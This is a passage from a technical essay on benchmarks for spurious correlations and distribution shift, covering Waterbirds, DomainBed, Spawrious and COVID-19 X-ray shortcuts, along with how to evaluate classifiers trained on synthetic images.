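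| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals or plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

Of the eight existing benchmarks that Bell and colleagues set out to assess, ImageNetBG was the only one to meet none of the requirements. Ordinary networks did about equally well on all its groups, and every method got about the same score. SubpopBench has no background labels for this dataset, so methods that need groups treat the classes as groups. SubpopBench also uses the original pictures, so the result doesn't count against the version with swapped backgrounds that Yuan and colleagues used.

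The pass marks are a matter of judgement. Bell and colleagues pass the animals or plants benchmark on the second requirement, with a spread of 2.96 points, but fail ImageNetBG, with 2.16. The top agreement score also needs some caution, because Waterbirds and Citybirds are near copies with the same K, and each probably raises the other's score.

K is low for MetaShift and even lower, at −0.47, for NICO++, where reweighting reduced the network's performance on the worst group. Gains on these versions of the two datasets may therefore have little to do with spurious cues. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the spurious correlation clearly causes much of the difficulty.

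K is less convincing as a guide to choosing a method than as a description of a benchmark. Bell and colleagues suggest calculating a new dataset's K and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the nearest K. On six of eight datasets, this beat the method with the best average over all benchmarks. But always using ReSample, which draws every group equally often, would have scored about half a point higher on average, mainly because of MetaShift, where the method chosen using K scored 72.3% and ReSample scored 80.0%.

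### When ordinary training is hard to beat

Benchmarks that test models under new conditions, such as a new drawing style, have a different problem. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, the test suite that includes PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet. Earlier papers used different networks, datasets and tuning, so their results were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested nine methods on seven datasets with the same setup and found that ordinary training, carefully implemented, matched the state of the art on all seven.

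Either the specialised methods don't work, or these datasets don't contain the problem those methods address. The second explanation has some support. Ye and colleagues note that splitting PACS by style produces diversity shift, while the coloured digits in the same suite produce correlation shift. A method that removes a spurious link helps little if the test changes only the style. For the same reason, Yuan and colleagues' gains on PACS are evidence that generated pictures help with new styles, but not that the classifiers stopped relying on a spurious cue.

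Later improvements on such benchmarks are also hard to interpret. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito et al., 2025) points out that they may come from stronger pretraining instead of better methods. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan et al., 2025) found that much of CLIP's performance on unusual styles comes from examples of those styles in its training data.

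### Accuracy on the line

Researchers have often found that models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data also have higher accuracy on shifted data. Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that the points for many models lie close to a straight line after a change of scale, as Teney, Lin and colleagues recount in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*:

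Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The pattern, known as "accuracy on the line", suggests that developers can focus on ordinary accuracy and expect robustness to follow. Many researchers have also taken it as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, conclude nearly the opposite, that a benchmark where accuracy on shifted data rises with accuracy on ordinary data may not contain a shift that penalises using a spurious cue. If using the cue harmed accuracy on the shifted data, models that used it more would do better on ordinary data and worse on shifted data.

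For example, suppose the bird is clear in 80% of the pictures, and every network classifies those correctly. In the other 20%, fog hides the bird. One network guesses and gets half of these right, and another classifies them by the background. The table gives the two networks' overall accuracies on test sets that differ in the share of birds shown on their usual background.

| Birds on their usual background | Network that guesses (%) | Network that uses the background (%) |
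|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in training | 90 | 99 |
| 70% | 90 | 94 |
| 50% | 90 | 90 |
| 5% | 90 | 81 |

The test set in which 70% of the birds are on their usual background is a real correlation shift, since the link between bird and background is much weaker than in training. But the link keeps its direction, so using the background still improves accuracy. Networks that use the background in a share u of the foggy pictures have an ordinary accuracy of 90 + 9u and a shifted accuracy of 90 + 4u. When shifted accuracy is plotted against ordinary accuracy, these networks lie exactly on a rising line, with those that rely most on the background at the top. If only 5% of the birds are on their usual background, shifted accuracy is 90 − 9u and the line slopes downward.

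In all four test sets, scoring each group separately shows which network uses the cue. Among birds on the unusual background, the network that guesses scores 90% and the one that uses the background scores 80%. The argument therefore applies mainly to benchmarks that report overall accuracy, and much less to Waterbirds and CelebA, where researchers report worst-group accuracy. When researchers test a model at another hospital, they usually report only an overall score.

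Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was trained to detect collapsed lungs but learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Such a model may also do well on a second hospital's X-rays if many of the patients there have tubes, yet miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on a cue. According to a related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one such condition is that the link between the cue and the label must reverse or become much weaker relative to noise. They audited image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, a collection of datasets with natural shifts, and in most of them found accuracy on the line, meaning that models with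 higher accuracy before the shift also tended to have higher accuracy after it. They recommend looking for outside events that change a correlation, such as a pandemic.

The coloured digits in DomainBed do include a reversal, since colour correlates with the label in the same direction in two of the three sets of data and in the opposite direction in the third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that standard methods did well on the first two sets and poorly on the third. Adding another set with the usual direction didn't close the gap, but adding one with the opposite direction brought the worst result much closer to the typical one, because the training data then contained the reversal.

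### Two objections to the argument

A cue is useful when its correlation with the label keeps the same direction. If the link between view and disease is the same at every hospital where a model will be used, a model that uses the view will make fewer errors on average. Stanford HAI accepts that ordinary benchmarks work well most of the time. These points don't make the benchmark a valid test of whether the model uses the cue, but they mean that failing to test for this is not always a practical problem.

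A rising line also doesn't prove that the cue kept its direction, because the pattern depends on which models the researchers compare. Suppose all the networks use the background in foggy pictures but differ in how much fog they can see through. A network that recognises 80% of the birds scores 99% on ordinary data and 81% on the reversed test set, while one that recognises 90% scores 99.5% and 90.5%. Both accuracies rise, although the cue does serious harm. To learn much from the line, researchers need to compare models that differ in how much they use the cue.

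### Where the line reverses

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed reversals because their models were too similar. They tested this on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides from several hospitals. They made 1,000 ordinary models by refitting the last layer of ten pretrained networks with different random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. They also trained 24,000 models with an extra loss that pushes last layers trained side by side to rely on different features.

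Among the ordinary models, longer training often raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals slightly and lowered it on the new one. The pattern was much clearer among the more varied models, whose accuracy on the new hospital first rose with accuracy on the familiar ones, then fell. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten pretrained networks together, the fall disappeared. The plot showed a vertical band of models with similar accuracy on the familiar hospitals and very different accuracy on the new one, as an earlier study had found.

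The fall was clearer for some pretrained networks than for others, so the Camelyon17 results alone are only suggestive. But Teney and colleagues found reversals on four of five other datasets. On Waterbirds, models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower worst-group accuracy. On WildTime-arXiv, where models sort abstracts of scientific papers into 172 categories, there was a trade-off between accuracy on papers from the training period and accuracy on papers from another period.

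Such a trade-off can be overcome, since the best published methods for Camelyon17 use extra knowledge about the task and beat all of these models on both kinds of data.

Models with higher ordinary accuracy can also do better on a shifted test set overall but worse on a subset of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed OODSelect, a program that searches for such subsets. It found them in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the test set. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* gives an example from chest X-rays, in which models with better overall results did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity.

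This search selects examples by their outcome, so even without a spurious cue it could find a subset on which accuracy falls as models improve. Mislabelled pictures would be enough to produce one, since better models disagree with wrong labels more often. The results are more convincing where the examples in a subset share a recognisable property, such as a disease, and the paper reports that its subsets do.

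*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that wrong training labels and irrelevant features can together be enough to make accuracy on shifted data fall as accuracy on ordinary data rises. A falling line therefore does not always mean that a benchmark is a good test of spurious cues. A network that memorises the wrong labels may do so through features that barely matter on ordinary data but cause errors after a shift. With wrong labels present, adding more training data raised ordinary accuracy and lowered shifted accuracy.

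### Choosing a model with shifted data

Every training method produces many candidate models, with different settings and lengths of training, and the rule for choosing among them can matter as much as the method. In the foggy-bird example, someone who chooses by accuracy on ordinary data will pick the network that uses the background, which scores 81% when the link reverses. The other network scores 90%, and someone with labelled pictures from the reversed test condition will pick it, gaining nine points entirely from the choice of model.

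Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing models and argued that a method without one is incomplete. Choosing a model with data from the test condition gives an optimistic score, because it uses labels from a condition that is supposed to be new. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that information from the test condition can leak in even under DomainBed's rules if researchers decide which settings to try after seeing what works on the test data. It recommends testing each model on several new conditions.

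Choosing models by ordinary accuracy has the opposite weakness. Teney and colleagues point out that it discards any model that is more robust but has lower ordinary accuracy, so a study that uses it may never show the benefit of a robust method. This could partly explain DomainBed's finding about ordinary training, at least where the test data reverse a cue.

Most of the worst-group scores for Waterbirds also depend on its balanced validation set. Bell and colleagues, for instance, chose models by their worst-group accuracy on that set.

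### A synthetic benchmark with reversed correlations

Generated images make it easy to build a test set in which a spurious correlation is reversed. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds. They captioned each picture with a model and discarded those whose captions lacked important words such as "dog".

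In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background in training. In the easiest split, 97% of the bulldogs in one training set and 87% in the other are in a desert, and the rest are on a beach. Every test bulldog stands on dirt, which was the labradors' background in training. A rule that uses only the background would be right for most training pictures and no test pictures.

In the many-to-many version, each pair of breeds shares two backgrounds. In the hardest split, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on beaches and in snow, while labradors and corgis appear on mountains and in deserts. The background narrows the four breeds to two, so a network never has to learn the difference between a bulldog and a labrador. In the test data, the pairs swap backgrounds, so a network that relies on the background rules out the correct breed every time.

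The table gives average accuracy in per cent for networks pretrained on photographs. CORAL, CausIRL and MMD-AAE penalise differences in features between the training sets. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) is designed to find features for which the same classifier is best in every training set.

| Method | ResNet-18, all splits | ResNet-50, all splits | ResNet-50, one-to-one | ResNet-50, many-to-many |
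|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.1 | 70.2 | 75.1 | 65.2 |
| GroupDRO | 63.5 | 72.6 | 77.8 | 67.3 |
| IRM | 60.6 | 71.9 | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| CORAL | 70.8 | 77.5 | 83.5 | 71.5 |
| CausIRL | 70.5 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 72.6 |
| MMD-AAE | 71.9 | 70.2 | 75.6 | 64.8 |

Every method scored 98% to 99% on test pictures with the training backgrounds, so these failures did not show up in ordinary accuracy. Ordinary networks often classified dachshunds in snow as labradors, the breed that had appeared in snow during training, which is consistent with the networks relying on the background.

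Lynch and colleagues used nearly the same tuning procedure as DomainBed but found clear differences between methods, which supports the view that DomainBed's datasets rarely test for spurious cues. But the ranking changed with network size. MMD-AAE was the best method with the smaller network and no better than ordinary training with the larger one. Lynch and colleagues chose models by accuracy on the training backgrounds. Teney and colleagues object that this left only models with almost the same ordinary accuracy, so the experiment could not have revealed a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness.

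### Synthetic training and synthetic tests

Spawrious is a fair way to compare methods that learn from the same pictures, but a riskier test for methods that generate their own training data. Qraitem and colleagues made their training images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which also generated the Spawrious images. A network trained on such images could learn how corgis look in this generator's output, which would help on Spawrious but not on photographs. In Qraitem and colleagues' experiments, networks trained with additive balancing did far better on synthetic test images than on photographs.

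The reversal in Spawrious applies only to the background. If the generator tends to show corgis in a particular pose or kind of light, it does so in both the training and test pictures, and a network that uses that cue will score higher on both. For every cue except the background, the benchmark then has the weakness that Salaudeen and colleagues criticise. The filter doesn't help, because a caption containing "dog" doesn't show whether the breed is right or which other features accompany it.

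Using a different generator for the test images reduces the problem, but two generators trained on similar web pictures may share biases. Photographs of the same breeds on swapped backgrounds would be a better test. Such photographs are scarce for the same reason that photographs of cows on beaches are, but a test set needs only a few hundred.

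## What passing several shifted tests does and does not establish

A few hundred photographs of dogs on swapped backgrounds can show whether a classifier still relies on the background, but not how it will do with a new camera or in another country, so studies of synthetic training data often report several shifted tests. What good scores establish depends on what each test changes and how the researchers chose the tests.

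### Five kinds of shifted test

| Test | What changes | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Reassigned values | Known backgrounds appear with other labels | Use of other cues, errors on new backgrounds |
| Attribute removed | The background is blank | Reliance on the background whenever there is one |
| Unseen value | The background is new | Reliance on the backgrounds the model knows |
| New site | Many things at once | Use of any cue that also works at the new site |
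| Paired edits | Only the background, in the same picture | Poor recognition of the core feature, use of cues that the edit leaves alone |

Hidayat (2026), in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested whether an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, relies less on image backgrounds than a single network does. The training pictures showed handwritten digits as black silhouettes on small photographs. Each digit had its own set of photographs, so the background alone predicted the digit perfectly. One test shuffled these sets among the digits, and another used photographs absent from training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 20 runs.

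| Backgrounds per digit | Test | One network | Eight networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Reassigned | 37.5 | 42.1 |
| 4 | Unseen | 45.7 | 67.6 |
| 8 | Reassigned | 71.3 | 88.4 |

With four backgrounds per digit, the ensemble gained 21.9 points on unseen backgrounds but only 4.6 on reassigned ones. Someone who ran only the unseen test would conclude that the ensemble had solved much of the problem. The gains probably differ because an unseen background isn't associated with any particular wrong digit, so the networks can rely on the digit's shape. But unfamiliar backgrounds may also cause errors of their own, so Hidayat bases conclusions about the shortcut mainly on the reassigned backgrounds.

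Hidayat also measured how often a model predicted the digit that the background was paired with in training. With eight backgrounds per digit, this rate fell from 26.9% for one network to 16.3% for the ensemble. The ensemble's accuracy and this rate add up to 104.7%, so at least 4.7% of the shuffled pictures must have counted towards both because their background still matched their digit. The rate would therefore be above zero even for a network that ignored backgrounds.

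A good score also applies only to the network that achieved it. The small network scored 71.3% on reassigned backgrounds, but two larger networks trained on the same kind of data with eight backgrounds per digit scored 13.0% and 26.6%.

Paired edits can reveal that a model relies on a cue even when ordinary scores do not. As Xing and colleagues strengthened the link between X-ray view and effusion in their training data, flipping the view changed more predictions, but AUC on real scans stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, a range that would not have raised concern.

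They also compared AUC on the two views, a common way to look for bias, and the remedies ranked differently on this measure. With the strongest bias, the gap between views was 0.030 after duplicating rare scans and 0.071 after adding flipped scans, although the flipped scans had reduced the rate of changed predictions far more. The gap is a poor measure of reliance on the view because AUC within one view compares only scans that share that view. A model could therefore add any fixed amount to the score of every PA scan without changing either AUC.

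### A cue that works in every test set

Suppose the style of the side marker on a chest X-ray agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of scans, and a model reads only the marker. It scores 95% on every test set that keeps this link, whether the scans come from one hospital or from twenty. Where the link is equally strong but reversed, it scores 5%. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, gives the general formula. If the label and the cue each take the values +1 and −1, and ρ is the average of their product, a rule that follows the cue has an error rate of

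(1 − ρ)/2

In the example, ρ is 0.9 where the link holds and −0.9 where it is reversed.

A model that uses only the lungs and is right 95% of the time everywhere would have the same expected score as this model on every test set that keeps the link between the marker and the disease. A good result on such a test set is equally likely from either model, so even twenty good results would not help the researchers tell which one they have. A single test set in which the marker is unrelated to the disease would distinguish the two, because the model that uses the marker would score 50%.

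In Li's simulations, the core feature can be unreliable too. In one of them, it matched the label in 77.5% of cases, while the cue matched the label in 90% of the training data. Given enough examples, logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, learned to follow the cue. It beat the rule that uses only the core feature on test data where the cue was right 85% of the time, but did worse than guessing when the cue was right only 35% of the time.

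Li also proves that when the core feature is always right, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights gives the cue some weight, but less than the core feature. All its predictions are correct, even on data that reverse the cue, so its use of the cue can't be detected from accuracy scores. This would matter if the core feature later became unreadable, as in a blurred scan, because the cue would then determine the answer.

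Real X-rays show the same pattern as the marker example. Zhang, Griner and colleagues took networks that could detect only an alteration of the image and tested them on a collection of COVID-19 X-rays. On the original scans, the networks' AUC for COVID-19 was between 0.49 and 0.56, close to guessing. It was 1.00 when the researchers altered only the scans with COVID-19, and 0.00 when they altered only the scans without it.

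### Shortcuts that survive a change of hospital

Developers of early COVID-19 detectors took X-rays with COVID-19 from one source and X-rays without it from another. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly, and the detectors could use it as a shortcut. In a 2021 article by the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school, Joseph Janizek calls this worst-case confounding.

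DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way these developers did. They combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays from publications and websites with the NIH collection of 112,120 scans. The networks lost half their predictive performance on a second dataset, whose positive and negative scans came from the same region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did badly on the first dataset, although the Spanish positive and negative scans had seemed much more alike than those in the first.

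To check whether the networks used the side markers, the researchers swapped the markers between a scan with COVID-19 and one without. This multiplied the negative scan's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only about four had a larger effect. They tested a single pair of scans, so the result shows that a marker can dominate a prediction but not how often it does.

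The networks' remaining performance on the second dataset did not necessarily come from signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray view in both datasets. Shoulder position also differed between positive and negative scans in a similar way in both datasets, and moving the shoulders in one scan had raised its predicted odds of COVID-19. They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease. That conclusion is plausible but partly inferred, because they did not measure how much the shared cues contributed to the external score. Testing the networks on an external dataset matched for positioning, view and sex would have measured this.

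Some shared cues also have a medical basis. In the Allen School's article, Alex DeGrave gives the example of a system that judges a patient to be elderly and infers a higher risk of COVID-19. Since age and risk are correlated at most hospitals, testing the system at more hospitals would make it look better without showing that it can recognise signs of the disease in the lungs.

Public test sets for language models share shortcuts too. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question is a phrase from a given text. They ranked the models separately by accuracy on five other datasets and by how little they relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. They measured reliance on a shortcut as the drop in accuracy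 between SQuAD validation questions where it gives the right answer and those where it doesn't.

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, and is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking of models by ordinary accuracy on SQuAD agreed fairly well with their ranking by dependence on shortcuts (τ = 0.70). Agreement was slightly better for three of the shifted datasets, but only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. The NaturalQuestions ranking put only about 55% of pairs of models in the same order as the shortcut ranking, compared with 85% for SQuAD. Choosing a model by its score on some of the shifted datasets could result in one that depends on shortcuts 23% more than the best available model.

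A model can pass several shifted tests and still rely on shortcuts, because the same shortcuts work in several of the datasets. A model trained on SearchQA lost 16% of its accuracy on questions that the shortcuts don't solve, while one trained on SQuAD lost 3%. But a dataset that contains shortcuts can still be a good test. Training on TriviaQA led to almost as much reliance on shortcuts as training on SearchQA, yet TriviaQA was one of the best datasets for identifying models that rely on them.

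### How many conditions a general claim needs

Passing a handful of shifted tests would support only a weak claim about new conditions, even if none of the tests shared a cue with the training data. Each condition, such as a hospital, counts as one piece of evidence for that claim, however many images it contributes. The 270,384 scans from Emory University that Khosravi and colleagues used make the result for Emory precise, but they are evidence about only one hospital.

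Suppose a model would fail at a share p of the hospitals where people will use it, with "fail" defined in advance as, say, an AUC below 0.8. If researchers draw k of these hospitals independently and at random, the model passes at all of them with probability (1 − p)^k. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Conditions tested, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
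|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

A model that passes at all five hospitals tested could still fail at almost half of all hospitals. With ten hospitals tested, the upper bound on the failure rate is 26% if the model passes at all of them and 39% if it fails at one. These figures assume that each hospital supplies enough scans to determine without error whether the model passes there.

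The formula assumes that test sets are drawn independently and at random, which is rarely true of public ones. Hospitals that publish their X-rays tend to be large, well-equipped research centres, and most studies use the same few collections. Image benchmarks contain the drawing styles and backgrounds that someone found easy to collect. Several test sets may also come from the same websites or use the same labelling program, so k of them count as fewer than k independent draws. A researcher who tries many test sets and reports only those on which a method works has not drawn them at random. For tests like these, the formula doesn't give a valid bound, and the true failure rate could be well above the figure in the table.

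An average over conditions can hide a failure in the one that matters most. A model that scores 95% under nine conditions and 5% under the tenth averages 86%, the same as a model that scores 86% under all ten. If only the tenth condition reverses the cue, only that score shows that the first model relies on it. Researchers should therefore report every condition separately, along with the lowest score.

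### How test conditions leak into training

A test condition is no longer new once information about it has influenced the model. With synthetic data, this can happen through the prompts. A researcher who knows that the test pictures show sketches, snow or lakes may ask the generator for those, as Yuan and colleagues did in their main experiments. Even prompts that avoid the test condition can still carry information about it if the researcher revises them after seeing test scores.

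The generator may also have learned the test condition from its own training data. In the RoentMod study, for example, RoentGen had been trained on data from one of the test hospitals. Using such a generator makes sense if the aim is a classifier that works under that condition, but a good score then doesn't show that the classifier would handle a condition absent from both its own training data and the generator's.

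Copies of the same example in both training and test data are a simpler problem. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake news dataset, lists them as a recognised form of leakage. Editing makes the copies easier to overlook. If a program edits every scan before the researchers divide the data, one version of a patient's scan can end up in the training data and another in the test data. Dividing the data by patient before any editing or generator training, as DeGrave and colleagues did with their real scans, prevents this.

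Information about the shift also leaks through tuning. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared choosing a model's settings on held-out data from the training hospitals with choosing them on data from a separate hospital reserved for this purpose. In one experiment, they added an artificial feature to patients' records. In the most biased version, the feature agreed with the label in 90% of the training data on average, 50% of the validation data and 10% of the test data. Although the validation and test hospitals have no patients in common, whoever tunes the model can learn from the validation data that the feature is unreliable.

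That warning is legitimate if the eventual user would also have access to such a hospital, but otherwise it makes the method look better than it is. The effect can be large. Zhang and colleagues recount that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that most of the gains reported on coloured digits disappeared when researchers stopped tuning on the test data.

### What a failed test shows

A low score on a shifted test shows that the model doesn't work well under that condition, which may be all a hospital needs to know. A spurious cue may be responsible, but the score may also be low because the new scans are blurrier, the patients have milder disease, or the hospital defines the label differently.

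DeGrave and colleagues considered this last possibility for their COVID-19 detectors. Many positive scans in the first dataset came from publications, which tend to show clear cases. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labelled positive may have had normal lungs. When they counted a Spanish scan as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, the drop in performance remained. Using simpler networks didn't reduce it either. Ruling out these explanations made the shortcut more likely, and swapping the markers then gave direct evidence of it.

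A cue can also lower a score by hiding useful information. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested its models on images in which artificial cues were equally common in every class, and on clean images without them. All the models did much better on the clean images. The paper suggests that the cues had degraded image texture, which such networks use heavily. The study also tested a network trained only on clean images, to separate this effect from reliance on the cue. That network had never learned the shortcut, so a fall in its score must have another cause.

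A model trained at the test hospital gives a similar point of comparison. Zhang and colleagues call it an oracle and treat its score as an informal ceiling. If the oracle does badly too, the scans or labels at that hospital are probably difficult. If it does well, the hospital's data differ from the training data in some way, but the difference could be in a cue or in the disease itself. Part of the oracle's score may also come from shortcuts that work only at its own hospital, so the ceiling can be too high.

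Counting the errors that follow the cue gives the most direct evidence. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this for robots that act on camera images and written instructions. In training, each task is paired with an irrelevant visual cue, and the test swaps the cues between tasks. The paper reports how often the robot succeeds and how often it attempts the task suggested by the cue instead of the one in the instruction. If a robot succeeded in 40% of attempts and followed the cue in 10%, the other 50% would be other kinds of failure, such as dropping the object. Synthetic data that broke the link between task and cue would not necessarily reduce those failures.

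### A design for testing synthetic training data

A study of synthetic data should compare several training sets and test every model in several ways. Before generating any data, the researchers should write down which cue they want to remove, what score counts as a pass, and which prompts they will use. Someone else should hold the final test sets until training is complete.

The comparisons between training sets show where an improvement comes from.

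| Generated images that break the link, compared with | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| The same number of generated images that keep the link | The effect of breaking the link, apart from the effect of extra variety |
| Real images alone, reweighted or with the last layer refitted | Whether new images add anything to better use of the existing ones |
| The same number of new real images from the same groups | What generating gains or loses compared with collecting |
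| Real objects pasted onto real backgrounds | Whether the method needs a generator |
| Real images duplicated to the same total | Whether the gain is due to longer training or to repeating rare groups |

Comparing against images that keep the link is especially important at new hospitals, because Khosravi and colleagues saw gains there from copies that left every correlation in place. Xing and colleagues did not compare their flipped scans with additional real ones.

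All the models need the same architecture, number of training steps and amount of tuning. Methods that use group labels should all get the same labels. Researchers should also generate each synthetic set several times.

Each test set then needs its own check. A classifier given only the suspected cue, such as the background with the bird cut out, shows how well the cue alone predicts the label. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* uses easy-to-run probes of this kind and argues that their success is a reason to doubt the benchmark before drawing conclusions about the model. If the probe scores 95% on an external test set, a model's good score there is no evidence that it ignores the cue.

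*When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), which studied fake news and sarcasm, proposes testing models on held-out data from the same source, on at least one other dataset, and with text length controlled. Researchers who use synthetic images need a similar control for each cue they claim to remove. For backgrounds, they can use real photographs with the backgrounds reassigned. With 400 of these photographs in each group, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 1.5 points, which is small enough to detect substantial reliance on the background. A good result supports the claim that the model relies little on the background, within the range of backgrounds tested.

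Paired edits support a narrow claim, that changing the attribute in a given picture rarely changes the prediction. The edits should come from a different generator than the training images, with random edits of the same size as a control. Pictures with a background absent from both the prompts and the validation set show whether the model works on that particular background. A claim about sites in general requires a random sample of the sites where people will use the model, and the number of sites sampled limits how strong the claim can be.

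The results are often more informative together than separately. If a model does well with reassigned backgrounds but badly at new sites, the synthetic images have probably stopped it from relying on the background, and the remaining errors need another remedy. If it does well at new sites but badly with reassigned backgrounds, the background probably predicts the label at those sites too, and the model will be reliable there only while that remains true.
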